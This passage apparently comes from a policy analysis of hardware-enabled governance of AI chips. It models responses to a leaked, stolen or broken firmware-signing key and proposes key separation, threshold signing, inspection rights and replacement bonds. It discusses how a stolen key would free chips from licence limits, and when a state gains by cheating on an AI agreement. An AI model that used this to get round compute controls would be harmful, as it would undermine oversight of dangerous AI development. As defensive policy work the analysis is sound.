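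China's government opposes hardware-enabled governance whether or not a key leaks, because it wants its companies to use fewer American chips. It accused Nvidia of having remote control over its chips when there was no public evidence of this. A real compromise would give it proof that someone other than a chip's owner can control the chip with a key. Buyers in allied countries would probably change their minds more, because they trust the chips more to begin with.

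### Failures that led to stronger controls

Congress has so far responded to the failure of chip controls by seeking more controls. Three weeks after the Semiconductor Industry Association's statement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill had become more urgent because a Supermicro co-founder had been indicted the week before for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China.

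The same thing happened in the autumn, after allegations of smuggling and espionage involving a former Megaspeed executive. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on exports, and that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. Tim Scott had not publicly backed the chip measures before 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At that day's hearing, Scott said trust was the central issue and asked whether companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

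In both cases legislators had someone to blame, and the controls that failed were paper licences that had never relied on a chip for enforcement. If a foreign intelligence service stole a root key, Congress might again blame the thief and demand tighter control. If the manufacturer had left the key on an unprotected server after promising that it was safe, legislators would have more reason to question hardware-enabled governance as a whole.

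Nuclear inspections offer a better test, because the verification system failed. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. Their mandate required them to concentrate on declared material, so they had little chance of finding anything else.

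Governments responded by giving the IAEA more access. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors at short notice to places that inspectors could not routinely visit before. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force. But the Protocol came six years after the war, and each state can choose whether to accept it. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

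Commercial trusted hardware has also stayed on the market despite repeated published breaks, including inexpensive physical attacks demonstrated in 2025. In 2026 chipmakers still sell processors designed to protect data from a machine's own operator.

### Why Clipper ended and the others survived

| Case | Had the operator warned of such a failure? | Was there a second layer? | Did users gain? | Was there an alternative? |
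|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | No | No, once the LEAF was false | Slightly, from strong encryption | Yes, free software without escrow |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq | No | Yes, inspections ordered by the Security Council | Yes, from nuclear trade and assurance about rivals | Nothing most states preferred |
| Commercial trusted hardware | Partly, since makers exclude some attacks from their promises | Often, through guarded buildings and contracts | Yes, from protection of their data | Few that are as fast or convenient |

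Three well-known cases cannot show how much each difference mattered, but they suggest that a regime can survive a failure without advance warning. The discovery in Iraq shocked governments, yet the safeguards survived. They were about twenty years old by then, and most of the world's states had joined the treaty. Clipper was barely a year old when Blaze found the flaw, and it had few users to defend it. A chip regime would be similarly vulnerable in its first years.

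A warning would still help with engineers, for the reason the calculation above gives, and an authority could easily provide one. Before selling the first chips, it could publish its estimate of the chance of losing the key, the steps it would take if that happened, and who would pay for them. If the key were then stolen, prompt disclosure would look like part of the plan. Neither side of the present debate has much reason to be so frank. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, and Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "an open invitation for disaster".

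The text of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes already allows on-site audits as a second layer. If a stolen key made location signals worthless, the Commerce Department could turn to audits without a new law. Under an act that required only operating licences, officials would have to ask Congress for a replacement just when the method's opponents were most persuasive. Legislators who want licences should therefore authorise audits in the same act.

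Location tools already benefit their users. Fudzilla reports that Nvidia first built its location software to help data center operators monitor their processors' performance, which they would still want to do after a compromise. An operating licence, by contrast, benefits the owner mainly by persuading a government to approve the sale. If governments stopped approving such sales after a compromise, foreign buyers would have no reason to accept licences.

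Engineers can fuse several keys into the next chips or require several signatures, so they can reject one design and keep the approach. Legislators, however, can ban sales. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures heading for the defence bill, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. If a licence check failed, Congress would be more likely to extend such a ban than to leave exports uncontrolled. Hardware-enabled governance could then become politically unviable while chip rules became stricter.

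If a key leaked today, many foreign buyers would stay with American chips because Huawei makes so few accelerators. But if a comparable chip is available by the time a key leaks, American companies could lose sales over even a small loss of trust. The Chinese government has already shown that it will accept some loss of performance to reduce its dependence on American chips.

Treaty partners would be the hardest to keep. A state that had bought governed chips could keep using them even if it no longer trusted the authority, but a state that had limited its own AI development would have to decide whether its rivals were still doing the same. It could leave on suspicion alone, and others might follow. Nuclear safeguards survived the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program partly because their members had an institution to strengthen and did not want more states to have nuclear weapons. An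 AI agreement would have the same chance only if its members still thought an AI race was more dangerous than the possibility of cheating, and if inspectors already had access to their data centers when the key was compromised.

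## Choosing a response in three worked cases

An authority that keeps its political support after a compromise still has to choose whether to accept, replace or inspect the ungoverned chips. It can compare the expected loss from each option. Some of the inputs are little better than guesses, but the arithmetic shows which guesses affect the choice.

Let *H* be the expected harm from misuse if the authority accepts the chips, which is the chance that the compromise causes a serious violation multiplied by the damage the violation would do. Replacement costs *C* and leaves a fraction *h* of *H*, from holdouts who keep their chips and from misuse before the new chips arrive. Inspection costs *K* over the chips' remaining life and leaves a fraction *m* of *H*, from violations that inspectors miss or discover too late to stop.

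| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | *H* |
| Replacement | *C* + *hH* |
| Inspection | *K* + *mH* |

Inspection is better than acceptance when *H* exceeds *K* / (1 − *m*). Replacement costs much more than inspection, so it is better than inspection only if *h* is smaller than *m* and *H* exceeds (*C* − *K*) / (*m* − *h*).

Every input in the next table is an assumption. The costs broadly follow the earlier estimates of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip for replacement and roughly $40 to $50 a chip each year for inspection. The harm figures have much weaker support.

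| Assumption | Case one: public leak | Case two: theft by a host state | Case three: broken algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected chips | 2 million | 200,000 | 30 million |
| Remaining life | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Chance of a serious violation | 5% | 24% | 25% |
| Damage | $100 billion | $250 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected harm, *H* | $5 billion | $60 billion | $500 billion |
| Replacement cost, *C* | $80 billion | $10 billion | $1,500 billion |
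| Harm left after replacement, *h* | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Inspection cost, *K* | $0.3 billion | $0.25 billion | $6 billion |
| Harm left under inspection, *m* | 40% | 30% with access, 90% without | 60% |
| **Loss from acceptance** | $5 billion | $60 billion | $500 billion |
| **Loss from replacement** | $81 billion | $58 billion | $1,850 billion |
| **Loss from inspection** | $2.3 billion | $18 billion with access, $54 billion without | $306 billion |

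The comparison treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $10 billion. A government that especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should enter a larger figure for the damage.

### Case one: a public leak among allied cloud companies

Someone posts the firmware-signing key for a two-year-old chip generation online. Allied cloud companies own 1.9 million of the 2 million chips, and smaller firms own the rest.

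On the first day, the authority can confirm the leak by computing the public key from the posted private key and comparing its fingerprint with the one in the chips' fuses. It then announces the leak, and officials stop relying on the chips' reports. The manufacturer starts fusing a different key into new chips and releases an update that makes the old chips check for a second signature.

Licences can speed up that update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, so a chip running official firmware would have to update before it could use its next licence. If licences last a week, nearly every honest owner would have to update within about a week. The authority should probably allow longer, because a faulty update could stop two million chips at once. This step protects honest owners but does not restore enforcement.

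During the first year, the authority accepts most of the chips at the cloud companies and checks them lightly. The companies confirm their inventories, keep metering their customers and agree not to resell chips without permission. Inspectors spend most of their time on the 100,000 chips at smaller firms.

Suppose those firms' chips account for $4 billion of the expected harm. Replacing the chips would cost $4 billion and leave 20% of the harm, for a total loss of $4.8 billion. If inspecting them costs $0.2 billion and leaves 40% of the harm, the total loss is $1.8 billion. Replacement is the better choice only if the expected harm from these chips exceeds about $19 billion.

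Only an error in *H* could change the choice for the whole generation, and the error would have to be very large. Inspection is the best response for any *H* between $0.5 billion and about $400 billion. If a violation would do $100 billion of damage, acceptance is best only when the chance of a violation is below 0.5%, and replacement is not best even when a violation is certain.

For the remaining three years, the main danger is resale. Cloud companies will retire the chips in large batches, and inspectors should watch the companies destroy each batch or transfer it to a registered owner. The authority can stop inspecting once a violator could train the same dangerous model without these chips.

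### Case two: silent theft by a state that hosts 200,000 chips

A state was allowed to buy 200,000 chips only because their firmware enforces operating licences. A year later, an informer reports that the state's intelligence service has copied the firmware-signing key. The expected harm is calculated from a 60% chance that the report is true, a 40% chance that the state would then commit a serious violation, and $250 billion in damage from that violation.

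American officials have considered attaching conditions to sales of this size. A draft rule would have required the host government to take part in approving more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for one company in one country, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. Only allies that offered strict security commitments and invested in American AI infrastructure would have qualified. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

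If inspectors cannot enter the state's data centers, all three responses are almost equally bad, with expected losses between $54 billion and $60 billion. If they can, a resident team of about 100 people reduces the expected loss to $18 billion. The choice therefore depends on *m*, which depends mainly on the inspection terms in the sales contract.

In the first week, the authority should tell its partners in confidence, delay further deliveries and send inspectors without revealing why. This works only if surprise visits are already routine, because otherwise the state would guess the reason. The inspectors read the firmware from about 300 randomly chosen boards. Finding no falsely signed file would prove little, since the state might be saving the key or using it only on hidden chips.

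The state might also report that some of its chips have gone missing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that denying licences to missing chips could rebuild confidence. That remedy would not work after this theft, so the seller should treat every missing chip as a possible violation.

The same report has a simple model of when a state would break an agreement to limit AI development. Let *U* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *w* the chance that the first side to cheat wins. Cheating pays if

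*U*(1 − *d*)*w* > 1

If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when *w* is above 74%. If the other side finds out quickly and responds, *w* stays near 50%. An undetected key theft could push *w* much higher, because the thief's chips would be unrestricted while its rivals' chips were still restricted. The authority therefore has a strong reason to investigate an uncertain report immediately.

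During the first year, access for inspectors also makes replacement worthwhile. The seller can deliver new chips in small batches, each only after inspectors have watched the destruction of the same number of old ones. If this reduces holdouts to 10% and inspections continue, the expected loss falls to

$10 billion + $0.25 billion + 0.1 × 0.3 × $60 billion = about $12 billion

This assumes that the state cannot steal the new key too. If the chance of a second theft is above 38%, the seller should keep inspecting the old chips and save the $10 billion.

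If the state refuses the exchange, the seller can stop supplying chips, parts and repairs, while its partners assume in their planning that the state has 200,000 unrestricted accelerators. If the state accepts, inspections should continue for the life of the new chips, because the state has already shown that it may be able to steal a key.

### Case three: a broken algorithm and no sound chips on sale

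Researchers find a way to forge the signatures that every chip generation now in use relies on, and no manufacturer yet sells a chip that checks any other kind of signature. If the researchers keep the method secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, the authority may have some time before others find it, though it cannot be sure that an intelligence service hasn't already done so.

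In the first week, the authority cannot protect the regime by changing keys, because a new key for the same algorithm would be just as weak. It can warn owners and release an update that makes chips whose owners cooperate also check a post-quantum signature. It can also ask the owners of the largest clusters to accept sealed power meters while it recruits inspectors. At the earlier staffing rate, 30 million chips would require about 3,200 people in the first year. The 60% for *m* in the table allows for the time needed to recruit them.

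Manufacturers also have to decide whether to keep selling vulnerable chips. Stopping sales would cost Nvidia alone roughly $108 billion in data center revenue each quarter. It would do little to hinder an evader who needs 10,000 chips, because 30 million vulnerable ones are already in use. A better rule would allow sales to owners who accept inspections and suspend sales to states that qualified to buy the chips only because they were governable.

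Replacing all 30 million chips early would not be worthwhile. Even if sound chips were available immediately and *h* fell to 20%, replacement would beat inspection only if the harm exceeded $3.7 trillion. But replacing some of the chips might be worthwhile. Suppose 1.5 million chips with poorly monitored owners account for half the expected harm, or $250 billion. Replacing them would cost $75 billion, while inspecting them would leave about $150 billion of harm. Replacement is better if it leaves less than 30% of that $250 billion.

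Whether it can do so depends on when sound chips go on sale. If holdouts account for 10% of the harm and the rest is spread evenly over five years, owners have to receive their replacements within about 13 months on average. Replacing 1.5 million chips with a quarter of Nvidia's current output would take nine months, so the first sound chips would have to go on sale within about nine months of the discovery. If holdouts account for 30% of the harm, even immediate sales would be too late.

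The authority should therefore spend first on getting a sound design into production. While the old chips remain in use, it can combine inspections with replacement for the riskiest owners willing to take part, and let growing sales of sound chips reduce the old chips' share elsewhere.

### Separate keys for batches and customers

Manufacturers have to prepare for these cases before they sell the chips. In the off-switch design, Petrie proposes a different key for each batch. With one key for a million chips, a single theft exposes them all. With ten keys for equal batches, it exposes 100,000, provided that the thief gets only one key. If a thief who gets one key has a chance *c* of getting the other nine as well, the expected number of exposed chips is

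100,000 + 900,000*c*

| How the manufacturer stores the keys | Assumed *c* | Chips exposed by one theft, on average | Cost to replace them at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | n/a | 1,000,000 | $50 billion |
| Ten keys in independent vaults | 0 | 100,000 | $5 billion |
| Ten vaults with some staff or software in common | 20% | 280,000 | $14 billion |
| Ten keys in one vault | 100% | 1,000,000 | $50 billion |

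Ten keys protect against a break-in only if they are kept in independent vaults, which also give thieves more targets. If each vault has a 5% chance of losing its key, the chance of losing at least one of ten is 40%. The expected number of exposed chips over the whole period is 50,000 whether there is one key or ten. Separate keys still help because each loss is much easier to repair. A quarter of Nvidia's output could replace the 100,000 chips that share a key in less than three weeks. Thieves also gain less from each theft, so fewer will think it worth the effort.

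The benefit also depends on how the manufacturer assigns keys to customers. If the 200,000 chips in case two shared one key that no other customer's chips used, stealing it would free only those chips, and a false signature made with it would point to the buyer. If the manufacturer divided the chips evenly among ten keys, stealing one key would free only 20,000 of them. The manufacturer could reserve ten keys for a buyer that might cheat and store them separately. None of this would help in case three, where every key uses the broken algorithm.

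### Signing that needs several parties

Petrie also proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. The number required affects both the risk of theft and the risk that the authority cannot sign when it needs to. The table assumes five signers, each with an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign.

| Signatures required out of five | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the authority cannot |
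|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 23% |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers two extremes, accepting any one state's signature and requiring every state's. A buyer worried about a remote shutdown might prefer chips that accept a licence from any one of several states, because disabling a chip would then require all of them to agree. But anyone who stole one of those states' keys could unlock the chip. For firmware updates, the basic proposal requires every approving state to sign. Each update expires after about three months, but a majority can extend it if the states disagree. Without that extension, a state that had found a way around its own chips' limits could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. The right to sign is therefore a share of political power, and *Resourced Authority*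 (2026) likewise treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority.

A system can require approval from a quorum even though one machine holds the whole key. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, examines a common arrangement in which a hardware security module collects approvals and then signs by itself. Anyone who compromises the module can sign without the approvals.

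In a threshold signature, by contrast, each party holds only a share of the key, and together they produce one ordinary signature. The chip's startup code needs no change, so this could work for some chips already on sale. But the parties have to generate the key jointly from the start, because splitting an existing root key would not remove a copy made earlier. Companies that store cryptocurrency already use threshold signing with elliptic curves. Threshold signing is less mature for the post-quantum standards. Researchers have published protocols for ML-DSA, but Porechna found no complete one for SLH-DSA that does not rely on a trusted party to create the key.

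New chips could instead count separate signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the chip checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates and accepts the update once it has enough. Different signers can then use different algorithms. Porechna warns that such a scheme is only as strong as the weakest group of signers that can approve an update. If three of five signatures are enough and three signers use elliptic curves, someone who breaks elliptic curves can forge an approval. The startup code should therefore require at least one post-quantum signature for every approval.

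### Inspection rights and a replacement bond

Making chip sales conditional on verification has precedents. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an American authorisation that required applicants to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country. Avellar notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security can make a sale conditional on checks by the exporter.

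A contract for governed chips should allow surprise visits from the day of delivery and let inspectors read the firmware on the boards. Stronger powers, such as resident inspectors and a supervised exchange of chips, should take effect when there is credible evidence of a compromise. The seller should not have to prove who stole the key, because that could take years. An independent panel could judge the evidence so the seller cannot invent a theft to get inspectors into a rival's data centers. Refusing entry or failing to account for a chip should count as a breach in itself.

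A replacement bond would back these terms with money. The buyer and the manufacturer would each pay into an account at a neutral bank before delivery. The manufacturer should contribute because it guards the key. After a compromise, the money would help buy new chips for a buyer that admits inspectors and hands in the old ones. A buyer that refused would lose its share.

For 200,000 chips at $50,000 each, a 20% bond would come to $2 billion, enough to replace 40,000 chips immediately. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, it would cost the contributors $100 million a year, or $500 a chip. The bond would mainly keep an argument about money from delaying the exchange when the buyer is willing to cooperate. It would not by itself deter a determined state, since freedom from the rules may be worth far more than the bond's $10,000 a chip.

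### Rehearsing the announcement

The authority and the manufacturer should practise their response at least once a year. An outside team could start the exercise by claiming to have a test key. The staff would challenge the claim, notify the other parties, install the second-key update on a small group of chips and send inspectors to a real site. The organisers should time each step and test what happens when the usual network is unavailable or the thief may be reading its traffic. Petrie suggests using satellite links and physical delivery to get licences to chips in an emergency, and the authority could send warnings and updates by the same routes.

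The authority can write most of the announcement in advance, with separate versions for a public leak, a suspected theft and a broken algorithm. Each version should give the affected serial numbers, what owners should install, and the time of the next statement. The section on the cause should include only what investigators have confirmed, so that the authority does not repeat Microsoft's mistake.
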